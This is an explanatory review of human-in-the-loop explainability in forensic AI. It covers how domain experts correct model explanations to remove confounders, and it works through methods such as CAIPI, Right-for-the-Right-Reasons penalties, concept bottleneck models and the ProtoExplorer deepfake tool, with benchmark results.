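# Limits of human-in-the-loop explainability: dependence on domain experts and the blurring of human and machine roles

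## What it means to put an expert in the loop of an explanation

Human-in-the-loop explainability is a way of building AI systems in which a person repeatedly inspects the explanations that accompany a system's outputs and corrects them to improve the system. That person is usually a domain expert, a specialist in the subject matter but usually not in machine learning. For example, a forensic examiner, who analyses evidence and may have to defend the result in court, might run a video clip through a deepfake detector, a program that looks for signs that someone has used software to swap or alter a face. The detector classifies the clip as fake and produces a heat map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the picture counted most towards the output. The brightest patch is on a small website logo in the corner of the frame. The examiner knows that a logo has no bearing on whether a face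 is genuine, so they mark the patch as irrelevant and send that correction back to the model.

Suppose the logo got its weight because most of the fake clips in the training data came from one website, which stamps its logo on everything. The logo is then a confounder, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. A detector that depends on it can do very well on test clips from the same collection and fail on a clip from a suspect's phone. The accuracy figures would not reveal this dependence, but the heat map does if someone who knows what a face swap looks like reads it.

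*On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback* (Michael, Acklin and Scheuerman, 2020) describes a map-making project from the US Naval Research Laboratory in which a tool named GRAIT helps an analyst trace the outlines of lakes in overhead images. GRAIT proposes a few points of the outline at a time, and the analyst drags the wrong ones into place. In the first three images of Johnson Lake, in Washington State, the shoreline ran in roughly the same place, but by the fourth the water had receded. A person could see the new shoreline clearly, while the model had tied the shoreline to its old position and got it wrong. The model also underestimated its own uncertainty, which matters because GRAIT relies on that estimate to keep each round down to about two wrong points. In a scenario the paper describes, the analyst gets ten points, eight of them wrong, and would finish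 sooner by drawing the lake by hand.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Explainable AI (XAI) methods, such as heat maps, aim to let people understand why an AI system gave a certain output. In *XAI-CF*, a review of these methods in cyber forensics (the gathering and analysis of evidence from phones, computers and other digital devices), Alam and Altiparmak (2024) ask that an explanation give authentic information about the AI system, meaning that it accurately represents the model's behaviour. They also ask that the people concerned with a case, from analysts to jurors, be able to understand and trust the explanation.

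An explanation that is "authentic" in this sense is more commonly called faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the model's output. A plausible explanation is one that a person finds convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For instance, an analyst who cannot read a neural network may train a small decision tree to imitate its outputs and read the tree instead, which gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Alam and Altiparmak warn that such a stand-in can match the original's predictions for different reasons, and that people who use it to weigh evidence could reach a different decision than they would have reached without it.

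The heat map with the logo was the opposite case. It was useful because it was faithful to the model but implausible to anyone who knows about faces. Suppose that after the examiner's correction, the next heat map highlights the edge of the jaw. The model may have stopped using the logo, or it may still use the logo as before and only the overlay has changed. The examiner sees the same sensible picture either way. Most of the difficulty with this kind of loop arises because the person making the correction judges plausibility by eye and cannot directly see whether the explanation is faithful.

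### Who controls the learning

Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, classify the ways a person can shape a model according to who controls the learning process.

In active learning, the system controls which unlabelled examples a person labels, and it commonly picks the ones it is least certain about. The deepfake detector would pick the clip whose score is closest to fifty-fifty and ask the examiner whether it is real or fake. The examiner has no say in which clip comes next. This method gets a model to a target accuracy with fewer labels, but people do not always tolerate it. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, describe an experiment in which people taught a robot by example. The robot's constant questions annoyed them, and some said they had begun to "turn their brain off" or had lost track of what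 they were teaching.

Interactive learning divides control between the person and the machine. Amershi and colleagues describe its updates as rapid (the model changes immediately after each input), focused (only one aspect of it changes) and incremental (the change is small). Their example of the older way of working is a project in which machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The practitioners computed a grouping and held a meeting, where the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters before the next meeting. Frustrated with this process, they wrote algorithms that let a person go through many alternative groupings in one sitting. With Crayons, an early system for separating an image's foreground from its background, people with no training in machine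 learning painted a few strokes, immediately saw how the system divided the whole picture, and put their next strokes where it had gone wrong.

In machine teaching, a person controls what knowledge the model receives and in what order. An examiner might start with clips where the seam of a swapped face is obvious, move on to clips where only the lighting is wrong, and add heavily compressed footage after the model can handle the rest.

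The examiner in the logo example is doing explanatory interactive learning, a kind of interactive learning in which the person corrects the model's explanations as well as its answers. If the clip really was a fake, the detector's answer was right. A label would have confirmed that answer, and the logo would have kept its weight or gained some. An examiner who can only label clips "real" or "fake" cannot correct the detector's reason when its answer is right.

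### The expert as reader and as teacher

An examiner in this loop is both the audience for an explanation and a teacher of the model. As the audience, the examiner has to read and understand the heat map, then decide how far to rely on the detector for this clip. Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues treat the two roles separately. They list explainable AI, where the model has to produce explanations for a person, apart from the forms of learning that they classify by who has control.

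In the forensic literature, "interactive" tends to cover both questioning an explanation and changing the model. Alam and Altiparmak list interactivity among the properties of a good forensic system, by which they mean that the user can ask follow-up questions about an explanation. Their example is an analyst who zooms in on part of a video frame to see how much it contributed to the score, which doesn't change the model. But when they recommend interactive learning, they mean that the expert's input does change the model. A system can offer one without the other, so a finding that examiners like to zoom in on heat maps doesn't show whether their corrections help.

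People move from reading explanations to teaching the program if the design lets them. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment by Stumpf and others, who showed people three types of explanation for how a program had sorted email messages. The explanations were on paper so that nobody would take them for a finished product, and participants could correct the program's mistakes in any form they liked. After reading why the program had gone wrong, they gave about 500 pieces of feedback of many kinds, which went well beyond supplying the correct label.

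A reader who misunderstands a heat map misjudges one clip, but a teacher who misunderstands it changes how the model handles later clips. How far the error spreads depends on a design choice that Michael and colleagues mention briefly. A laboratory can run one central model that pools corrections from several analysts, or give each analyst a local copy that adapts to that person. With a central model, one analyst's error can affect colleagues' cases. Local copies could give two analysts in the same laboratory different explanations for the same clip, which a defence lawyer could use to challenge the evidence.

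### The case for interactive learning in forensics

Alam and Altiparmak grade systems on a four-step scale, from opaque ones, whose workings nobody outside can see, to "truly explainable" ones, which supply reasoning in terms that people understand. They think the top step is very hard to reach in forensics, and they regard a human in the loop as the most vital technique for getting there. They recommend interactive learning, the middle of the three forms of learning, partly because much forensic data is raw binary material, such as the contents of a disk, malware, images and video. This material has little structure for a model to work from, and a person can supply some. A forensic expert who takes part in the learning also improves what the model knows and, they argue, its explanations as a result.

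Both are reasons to have an expert somewhere in the process, but it is less clear that they favour shared control. An examiner who labels clips on request also adds structure to raw data, and one who plans a whole course of lessons adds more. The logo suggests a better argument for shared control. Before the heat map appeared, the examiner had no reason to plan a lesson about logos. Active learning would probably not have revealed the error either, because it selects clips the detector is uncertain about, and a detector that relies on a logo is confident about clips that contain one. The error comes to light only when the system shows what it based its decision on and the examiner is free to object.

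Alam and Altiparmak also argue that a human in the loop should make the result more trustworthy, because people generally trust explanations from humans more than those from machines. But this argument concerns plausibility, since a jury could well have more confidence in an explanation because an examiner helped produce it, even if it is no more faithful than before. The same review lists the human in the loop among the sources of bias in forensic AI. The forensic loop that it cites as a recent proposal was still under development, with no experiments to report.

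### Three criticisms and their changing wording

Alongside the recommendation, Alam and Altiparmak briefly repeat three criticisms, citing earlier work: interactive learning mixes AI and human aspects, it depends on a human expert, and too few researchers have studied the human's role in XAI. Their version of the first criticism differs considerably from the one in the earlier work.

Michael and colleagues write that perhaps the most obvious shortcoming of interactive learning is that the interface and the model "must be tightly coupled to a specific application". GRAIT's draggable points, for example, suit shorelines but would be no use to a translator. Developers therefore have to build and study each tool around one workflow, whereas a conventional classifier is largely general-purpose and needs only new parameters and class labels.

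Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, whose review appeared online in 2022, cite that paper and write that aspects of machine learning become intermingled with aspects of human-computer interaction. HCI can stand for "human-computer interface" or "human-computer interaction", and the change from the first to the second moves the subject from a piece of software to what happens between a person and the software. They still draw the same conclusion, that each system needs to be built and studied on its own. Alam and Altiparmak describe the shortcoming as "the intermingling of AI and human aspects" without stating a consequence, and they keep the phrase in their 2026 revision.

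They most likely only meant to shorten their source. But in a paper about evidence for courts, the shortened version reads as a much larger claim, that one can no longer tell the machine's contribution to a result from the human's. Michael's team would have accepted a tool whose interface fits only one task, as long as someone was willing to pay for it. A court that cannot tell whether an explanation reflects the detector or the examiner has a different problem, which no amount of spending on software will solve.

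The criticism about experts is more recent. Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues name the need for human experts as the other shortcoming of interactive learning, and Alam and Altiparmak specify forensic experts. Michael and colleagues don't include this need in their list of shortcomings, which consists of the coupling, slower performance than deep models, and overfitting of the Johnson Lake kind. They treat the analyst's expertise as the method's main attraction, because with an interface that fits the task, the analyst doesn't have to learn data science. Active learning and machine teaching have a similar dependence, since active learning needs someone to answer its queries and machine teaching needs an expert with a plan. The three methods differ in how much of the expert's attention they require and when they require it.

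The third criticism comes from *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, a research agenda that Abdul and colleagues published in 2018. Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues cite it for the view that the human role in explainability is understudied. Alam and Altiparmak also cite it, but for a sentence about how things stand "currently", so they use an observation from 2018 to describe the field eight years later. Independent support for the view came in 2020, when Michael and colleagues found that the developers of an interactive translation system had claimed it eased translators' mental load without doing any research on translators to support this. The GRAIT study had fixed the expected number of wrong points at two throughout and never tested how other loads would affect an analyst.

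### The broader claim about mixing

The reviews by Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues and by Alam and Altiparmak survey other people's work and do not test whether human and machine contributions become inseparable. The claim has an earlier and better source than the remark about interfaces. In 2014 Amershi and colleagues argued that in rapid, focused and incremental learning the user and the system influence each other, which makes it difficult to separate their effects on the resulting model. Dudley and Kristensson, in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, call this process "co-adaptive". Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems*, report on a workshop that discussed how to evaluate such systems both part by part and as a whole, human intelligence included.

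*Power to the People* reports observations of students on a music course who used a program named Wekinator to build instruments that turn gestures into sounds. As they trained their instruments, the students learned to give clearer examples, and some changed their goals to suit what the program seemed able to learn. A professional cellist who was training it to recognise bowing gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. These cases show convincingly that the person and the program influence each other, but they do not measure how much each contributed to the finished model. Musicians also lose little by changing which instrument they build, but an examiner who accepts a different standard of proof may lose the case.

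Researchers can isolate the expert's influence on the model, although Amershi and colleagues at one point call it impossible to study the system in isolation from the user. A developer can save the model before and after each correction and run both versions on the same clips to see what the correction changed. Researchers can also replace the expert with a script that always gives the right correction, to see what the method achieves without human error. The model's influence on the expert is harder to measure, because researchers can't return an expert to the state they were in before they saw the heat map. They have to compare experts who have seen the model's output with experts who have not.

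## How an expert's correction changes the model

An examiner's mark on a heat map changes the detector only after a developer converts it into a form that training can use. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how much each feature counts, to reduce its loss. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. An ordinary loss only compares outputs with labels, so it cannot use an examiner's remark that the label was right but the logo was irrelevant.

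In very simple models, the expert can make the change by hand. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows which words it uses to tell work messages from personal ones. The user can raise or lower the importance of any word directly. A deepfake detector may have millions of weights, and no single weight represents the logo, so the correction has to change the weights indirectly. Developers can add training examples or add a term to the loss. They can also build the model around named intermediate concepts, which the expert can overwrite.

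### One round of the loop

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes a loop in which an expert helps train a model. The system picks a case from a pool of unlabelled ones, the model predicts a label, and an explanation method shows which parts of the input counted towards it. The expert looks at the case, the label and the explanation together and replies. The system adds the reply to the training set and retrains the model. The loop repeats until the expert reaches a set limit on answers or the model is good enough.

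The expert's task depends on whether the model's label and explanation are right. If both are right, the expert adds nothing. If the label is wrong, the expert corrects it and leaves the explanation alone, even though the explanation may contain clues to the cause of the mistake. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, as with the logo, the expert marks the parts of the input that should not have influenced the label.

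Teso and Kersting took their selection rule from active learning, and that rule would rarely pick the clips with the logo. They warn that a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad in the first rounds and can draw the expert's attention to the wrong things. They propose showing explanations only after some rounds of plain labelling.

### Adding counterexamples

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, converts each correction into new training examples. It uses the explanation method LIME, which alters parts of an input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The expert marks the parts that LIME wrongly lists as relevant. For each marked part, CAIPI makes several copies of the case, changing that part and keeping everything else, including the label, the same.

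For the deepfake clip, the copies would show random noise, a blank patch or another logo in the corner, and all would keep the label "fake". A detector that relies on the original logo misclassifies these copies, so retraining pushes it towards features that all the copies share. CAIPI can also fill the marked part with whatever appears there in other examples of the same class. That would do little here, because most of the other fakes carry the same logo.

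Teso and Kersting tested the idea on an altered version of fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added a 4 × 4 pixel patch to a random corner of every picture. The shade of the patch indicated the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a small neural network scored 48% on the test pictures. One counterexample for each training picture raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. A script, rather than a person, marked the patch correctly and completely in every picture.

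The method can be applied to any kind of model, but the model must be able to express the rule the expert has in mind. In a second test, the pictures obeyed two colour rules at once, so labels could not show which rule the model should learn. Corrections steered one classifier towards whichever rule the script favoured, but had little effect on another. The second classifier's mathematics led it to spread its weights over many pixels, while the rules involved only a few.

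### Penalising the wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction into the loss. Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how quickly the output would change if someone nudged each feature of the input. A large gradient on the logo's pixels means that the detector is sensitive to them. The expert's correction is a mask A, with a 1 for every feature that should not count and a 0 for the rest. Training then minimises

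loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ (A · ∂/∂x Σₖ log pₖ)² + a small penalty on large weights

The cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification, and it grows as the model gives the true label a lower probability. In the middle term, x is the input features and pₖ is the model's probability for class k. The mask removes every feature that the expert did not mark, and λ sets how much the remaining gradients count relative to the cross-entropy.

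A logistic model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose such a model has two features, the second of which is a confounder, and receives the input (1, 1) with true label 1. A version with weights (1, 2) relies mostly on the confounder, while a version with weights (3, 0) ignores it. Both totals are 3, so both versions give the true label a probability of 0.953, with a cross-entropy of 0.049.

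The penalty is the square of the slope of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to the second feature, where p and 1 − p are the probabilities of the two classes. That slope is (1 − 2p) times the feature's weight. Here 1 − 2p is −0.905, so a weight of 2 gives a slope of −1.81 and a penalty of 3.28. A weight of 0 gives a penalty of 0.

| | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true label | 0.953 | 0.953 |
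| Cross-entropy | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Penalty before λ, confounder marked: A = (0, 1) | 3.28 | 0 |
| Penalty before λ, sound feature marked by mistake: A = (1, 0) | 0.82 | 7.37 |
| Cross-entropy on a counterexample (1, −1) with label 1 | 1.31 | 0.049 |

Both models fit the label equally well on this case, so only the expert's mask distinguishes them. The usual penalty on large weights would even slightly favour the wrong model, whose squared weights sum to 5 (1² + 2²), compared with 9 (3²) for the other. CAIPI would use the same correction by flipping the confounder to −1 and keeping the label, which lowers the first model's probability for the true label to 0.269 (last row of the table).

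In the fourth row, the expert mistakenly masks the sound feature, and the loss penalises the good model nine times as heavily as the bad one. The loss does not depend on whether the expert is right. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this, in effect, with the two-rule colour pictures that Teso and Kersting later borrowed. Their network always learned the rule about the corner pixels, but when they masked the corners it switched to the other rule, even though both were valid.

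The formula's penalty also disappears when a two-class model is exactly undecided, however much the model depends on the confounder, because p is 0.5 and 1 − 2p is zero. A correction therefore has the most effect on cases where the model is confident, which active learning tends to skip.

Developers still have to choose λ. Normally they would try several values and keep the one that performs best on held-out data, but held-out data from the same collection contains the same confounder, so a model that uses it scores well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are of similar size. If λ is far too high, the labels have little effect on training and the model's predictions are no better than chance.

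They also tried the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with the same kind of tell-tale corner patch. Their network scored 96% on ordinary digits and 55% on the decoy test set, and training with masks over the patches raised the decoy score to the ordinary level. On the colour pictures, changing the network's rule took about 1,000 masked examples, 5% of the data, or only 50 if the program put masked examples into every training batch.

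### Correcting a named concept

Masks are awkward for expressing an opinion about a feature such as a bone spur. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) divides the model into two stages. The first predicts a list of concepts that people have named in advance, and the second predicts the final answer from that list alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, they can change that entry, and the second stage recalculates the answer.

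They tested this on knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, to predict a grade for the severity of arthritis. Making the model base its grade on the concepts did not reduce its accuracy. Its typical error was about 0.42 grades, against 0.44 for a conventional network. Correcting just two concepts per x-ray lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On bird photographs, with 112 attributes and 200 species, the best concept model misclassified 19.9% and the conventional network 17.5%. The corrections came from values already recorded in the datasets, not from a radiologist reviewing the model's predictions.

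This kind of correction changes one answer but not the model's weights. If the next x-ray contains the same artefact, the model will report the same bone spur. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory that stores each correction and applies it to later cases. Its experiments assume that the person is always right. If an examiner made a mistake, the memory would apply it to other people's cases too.

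The order of the corrections matters a great deal. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) found that a good rule for choosing which concept to correct can reduce the error more than tenfold compared with the usual procedure, for the same number of corrections. In *REC-CBM* (2026), which applies concept models to grading students' written answers, the first few corrections brought most of the benefit. Correct edits improved the grading, and wrong or random ones made it worse.

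Even an accurate correction can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program strengthened the concepts that were present in each bird photograph, and accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%. The program fixed 60.67% of the wrong answers but made 9.92% of the right ones wrong, which is about 143 and 76 birds out of 1,000. An expert who corrects a concept in a single case cannot tell from the average whether the correction helped or harmed that case.

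People also make mistakes, and a model can allow for them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates users who give the wrong answer 20% of the time. On the bird photographs, a model that treated each answer as probably right scored 93.7 on a summary measure of performance across rounds of correction, while the competing models scored at most 84.0. The developers had to supply the error rate, and a laboratory would first have to measure its own examiners' error rate.

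### The sugar beet experiment

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) reported an early trial on real laboratory data in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They took 2,410 images of small discs of sugar beet leaf, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot, using a camera that records many wavelengths beyond the visible ones. A neural network told healthy from infected discs with 99% accuracy, which the team found suspicious for such a hard task.

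Heat maps showed that the network recognised infected leaves by the agar, the jelly on which the leaf discs lay. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but that clue would be no use in a field. A plant physiologist decided that the network should never rely on the background. The team turned that decision into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty. Accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95%, and the heat maps now highlighted the leaf, often the diseased spots.

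The team chose a value of λ that made the heat maps look sensible, so the improved maps are weak evidence that the network had changed. A better test was to erase the agar from the test images. When the team filled the background with the average colour of the whole training images, the uncorrected network's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level, while the corrected network reached 82%. When they used the average colour of the background alone, the figures were 81% and 87%. The correction therefore improved accuracy by 32 points in the first test and 6 in the second.

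The correction did not fully work with ordinary colour versions of the same images. The team tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network stop using the background in every run. The team points out that the network trained on the full range of wavelengths mainly used light outside the visible range once it had to use the leaf, and the colour images lacked that information. An expert can rule out the wrong features, but training has little to replace them with if the data contains no valid features that are strong enough.

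The same paper describes a case similar to the deepfake detector's logo. In a public set of photographs, many of the horse pictures had a source tag in the bottom left corner, and a classifier used the tag to recognise horses. After corrections, its heat maps no longer highlighted the tag. Accuracy fell from 78% to 73% on test pictures from the same collection, where the tag was still a useful clue, so a laboratory that judged the correction by that figure would have rejected it.

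### What the benchmarks found

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six ways of using corrections under the same conditions. They used both Decoy MNIST and its clothing version, as well as ISIC19, a set of about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions with coloured patches next to some benign lesions.

On the decoy digits, a network without corrections scored 78.9%, and all six methods raised it to between 96.6% and 99.1%. The methods differed more on the clothing pictures. There, a network trained without decoys scored 89.1%, and one trained with decoys and no corrections scored 58.3%. The table shows the change from 58.3%, in percentage points, for masks of three qualities. An incomplete mask covers half the area it should. An irrelevant mask covers a few pixels outside both the decoy and the garment.

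| Method | How the correction enters | Correct mask | Incomplete mask | Irrelevant mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Penalty on input gradients | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G | The same penalty on a GradCAM heat map | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | Penalty that also uses each example's influence on training | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | Penalty on a score for the marked region | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
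| HINT | Reward for attention to the right region | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| CE | Counterexamples, as in CAIPI | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

With incomplete masks, counterexamples lost almost all their benefit, because the altered copies still contained half of the decoy and the network kept using it. RRR, the penalty from the worked example, kept about three quarters of its gain. Friedrich and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that incomplete masks are nearly as good as correct ones. An examiner who paints over most of a logo but misses its edge would probably do more good with a penalty than with counterexamples.

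The last column shows whether a method responds to what the expert marks. A mask on empty pixels should change nothing, and with RRR and counterexamples it changed little. With CDEP it produced most of the improvement of a correct mask, so an examiner could mark the wrong pixels and still conclude that the correction had worked. With RBR it wrecked the model in some runs. None of these masks covered the garment, so the benchmark does not test what happens when an expert confidently marks real evidence as irrelevant. The worked example suggests that this mistake would be the most harmful.

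The methods also differed in how many corrections they needed. RRR needed masks for only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images, while counterexamples were needed in considerably larger numbers. These decoys are easy to correct for, however, because every patch has the same shape and size and always sits in a corner. Friedrich and colleagues also tried correcting a network that had already trained on decoys for 50 rounds, much as a laboratory would have to correct a detector already in use. Four of the six methods recovered the lost accuracy.

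The skin photographs were harder. No method improved on the uncorrected network's 88.4% for images without patches, and RBR fell to 80.3%. The heat maps still improved. With RRR-G, the share of the patch that the GradCAM map highlighted fell from 35.2% to 0.9%. Yet the corrected network scored 92.3% on a test set whose benign images had patches and 88.4% on one whose benign images had none, almost the same as the uncorrected network's 93.0% and 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues take the gap between the two test sets as a sign that the networks still used the patches to some extent, though images with patches may be easier for some other reason.

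*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) compares CAIPI, RRR and a combination of the two on 1,830 everyday photographs of single people, labelled male or female. Instead of an expert's corrections, the study used outlines of the person and marked everything outside them as irrelevant. The uncorrected network scored 74.58%. Only two of the 22 corrected versions did better, and the best scored 75.42%, a gain of about two pictures in a test set of 257.

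The corrections changed the network's attention far more than its accuracy. The version of CAIPI whose heat maps best matched the outlines raised the match score from 0.316 to 0.502, while its accuracy fell to 66.10%. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the loss may only mean that the network had stopped using background clues that worked in that collection. Without a test set free of those clues, nobody can tell whether a correction worked or damaged the model. Schramowski and colleagues had to make such a test set by hand.

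In most settings, corrections on cases where the network was confident and right worked better than those on cases where it was unsure. Satriani and colleagues note that active learning usually shows the opposite. The vanishing penalty in the worked example may partly explain the advantage of confident cases, though the pattern also held for CAIPI's heat maps, which involve no such penalty. With five counterexamples for each uncertain picture, CAIPI's attention to the background was worse than before any correction.

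### Confounders that nobody can mark

The masks described so far each cover an area of the frame, but some confounders aren't confined to an area. Suppose all the fake clips in a training set had gone through a particular video compressor. The compressor would leave traces in every pixel, including those of the face, so an examiner would have to mask the whole frame to cover them.

A confounder can also occupy the same pixels as the evidence. Satriani and colleagues' outlines include clothing, so their corrected networks could still base their predictions on clothes. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) introduces a set of test images, CLEVR-Hans, built around this problem. If the right answer depends on an object's shape, and every object of that shape in the training data is grey, a heat map that highlights the object looks correct whether the model uses shape or colour. The paper proposes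 a model that describes each object by its properties, so that a person can give it a general rule such as "never use the colour". This works only for properties that the model has a name for. Some forensic detectors instead let examiners edit prototypes, which are stored pieces of training examples and need no names.

Sometimes an expert's correction involves more than telling the model to ignore a feature. Ross and colleagues recall a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in patients with pneumonia. Asthma raises the risk, but the patients with asthma in the data had received better care because of it. Masking asthma would stop the model from lowering its risk estimate for these patients, but would also prevent it from using a real risk factor. The expert's actual correction is that asthma should raise the estimate, which a mask of ones and zeros cannot express.

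### Explanations that misreport the model

Both counterexamples and penalties depend on an expert reading an explanation. If the explanation leaves out the confounder, the expert sees nothing to correct. In one of Friedrich and colleagues' examples, a GradCAM map of the uncorrected digit network did not highlight the decoy at all, although the test scores showed the network relied on it.

A penalty is also hard to check, because training improves the same explanation that the expert uses to check the result. On the decoy digits, Friedrich and colleagues found that RRR reduced the highlighted share of the patch from 23.1% to zero when measured with input gradients, the explanation that RRR penalises, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% when measured with LIME. Accuracy had fully recovered, so LIME may have been wrong. In a real case, without a clean test set, an examiner would have two contradictory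 heat maps and no way to choose between them. A laboratory can at least avoid checking a correction with the same method that produced it, though this doesn't settle whether the corrected explanation is still faithful.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) scores explanations by how much they help correct a model, rather than by how they look. The explanations are altered images that would change the model's answer. A simulated user with perfect knowledge uses these images to correct the model, and the score is the share of the model's errors that disappears after retraining.

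In a concept model, the value for "bone spur" can carry extra information about the image, which the second stage learns to use. Researchers call this leakage. When a radiologist replaces the value with the correct one, the extra information is lost, and the model's answer may get worse. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty against leakage, and accuracy then rises steadily with each group of corrected concepts. Some designs let some information from the image bypass the concepts entirely, usually to gain accuracy. An expert can correct every concept in such a model without affecting the information that bypassed them. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) cites earlier findings that these designs degrade significantly.

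### Models that move to another confounder

A mask rules out one reason for a prediction without specifying its replacement. In the worked example, any model with a weight of zero on the second feature incurs no penalty. If a third feature also happened to match the labels, a model that relied entirely on it would score as well as the sound one.

Ross and colleagues used this freedom to handle cases where no expert is available. Their program trains a model, masks the features it relied on, trains another, and repeats, so that an expert can later choose among models that rely on different features. On the decoy digits, the second model already no longer relied on the patch. But by the last round, when the better features had also been masked, some models relied on the patch again.

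*MiMu* (2025), a paper on shortcuts in image and language models, cites earlier work in which reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut increased its dependence on others. Friedrich and colleagues found a second confounder in the skin photographs. After RRR discouraged the model from using the coloured patches, the heat maps highlighted the dark corners in some photographs. They count this as a benefit because nobody had known about the corners before.

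A correction helps only if someone checks the model again afterwards. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that people have to know about a shortcut before they can remove it. Rewarding the model for using the right region, as HINT does, directs it towards the correct evidence as well as away from the confounder, but this requires an expert who knows exactly where the evidence lies, and it does not guarantee that the model will stop using the confounder. An examiner who has removed a logo as a shortcut therefore has to check new heat maps, preferably on clips from another source, because the detector may now depend on the colour of the studio wall.

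## What forensic examiners do in the systems built for them

In most experiments on correction methods, the corrections came from scripts or existing annotations. Few forensic systems take corrections from working examiners. Alam and Altiparmak list 19 works on XAI in cyber forensics from 2016 to 2025, and only two put an examiner in the loop. One is ProtoExplorer, a program for analysing suspected deepfake videos, which its developers designed with experts from the Netherlands Forensic Institute. The other is a proposal for investigating software vulnerabilities and includes no experiment. Many of the remaining 17 give examiners an explanation to read, such as which parts of a file led a program to identify the file's type.

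### Decisions by people who are not model experts

In forensic work, the domain expert, not the model expert, is responsible for the decision. Krishnan and Hofmann (2021), in *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)*, identify this as the underlying problem in designing AI systems for examiners. In their example, a firearms examiner places two bullets under a comparison microscope and judges by eye whether the scratches from the gun barrel agree. A statistical program instead scans the scratched areas and compares them numerically. Each bullet in the example has six such areas, which makes 36 pairs, and six of those should match if the same gun fired both bullets. The program scores every pair and combines the scores into one for the two bullets. The examiner, who typically has little statistical training, has to interpret these numbers and explain them in court.

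Krishnan and Hofmann propose showing the examiner one layer of the analysis at a time, starting with the overall scores. They reject starting with the scans because an examiner who had already formed an opinion would be more likely to override the model. They want the examiner to draw the same conclusion from the scores as a statistician would. That could keep examiners from misreading the scores, but it would not help them notice when the model is wrong, which a correction loop requires. The argument for this order also rests on psychological experiments with other tasks.

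### The network behind ProtoExplorer

ProtoExplorer (de Leeuw den Bouter, Lloret Pardo and colleagues, 2023) lets examiners change the model itself. The program runs on an existing detector, the Dynamic Prototype Network (DPNet), which compares a disputed video with prototypes taken from its training videos. Each prototype shows a small part of a face over ten consecutive frames.

The detector crops the face from a frame and adds nine images that record the motion between the frames that follow. A large neural network, the encoder, converts this input into a 16 × 16 grid. Each location in the grid holds 256 numbers that summarise what the face looks like there and how it moves.

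DPNet has 20 prototypes for genuine ("pristine") videos and 20 for manipulated ones, and each prototype is also a list of 256 numbers. The network calculates how similar a prototype is to every location in the grid and keeps only the highest score. It does this for all 40 prototypes, and the last layer then weighs the 40 results:

score for "manipulated" = Σⱼ wⱼ × maxₗ s(zₗ, pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is prototype j, zₗ is the list of numbers at location l, s measures their similarity, and wⱼ is the prototype's weight. A second set of weights gives the score for "pristine". Training pushes the weights between each prototype and the opposite class towards zero, so a "manipulated" prototype mostly counts towards the "manipulated" score.

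The prototypes begin as random numbers. Every five training steps, the training program replaces each one with the most similar piece of the training videos. An examiner can therefore play the clip a prototype came from and look for signs they already know, such as a wobbling face, blurred edges or skin that is too smooth.

Cropping removes some confounders before they reach DPNet. It would cut out a website logo in the corner of the frame, but not the traces left by video compression.

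### What the examiner can change

The examiner analyses a disputed video on one screen, where they can select a stretch of it and see the scores for both classes in each frame and which prototypes contributed most. If those prototypes do not explain the result convincingly, the examiner can change them on a second screen.

The second screen lists the prototypes in order of weight. The examiner can inspect one as a clip or as still frames, see where it came from in the original video, and delete it or replace it with another piece of a training video. Before the examiner confirms the change, the program tests the new model on separate videos and shows how its accuracy and other properties would differ.

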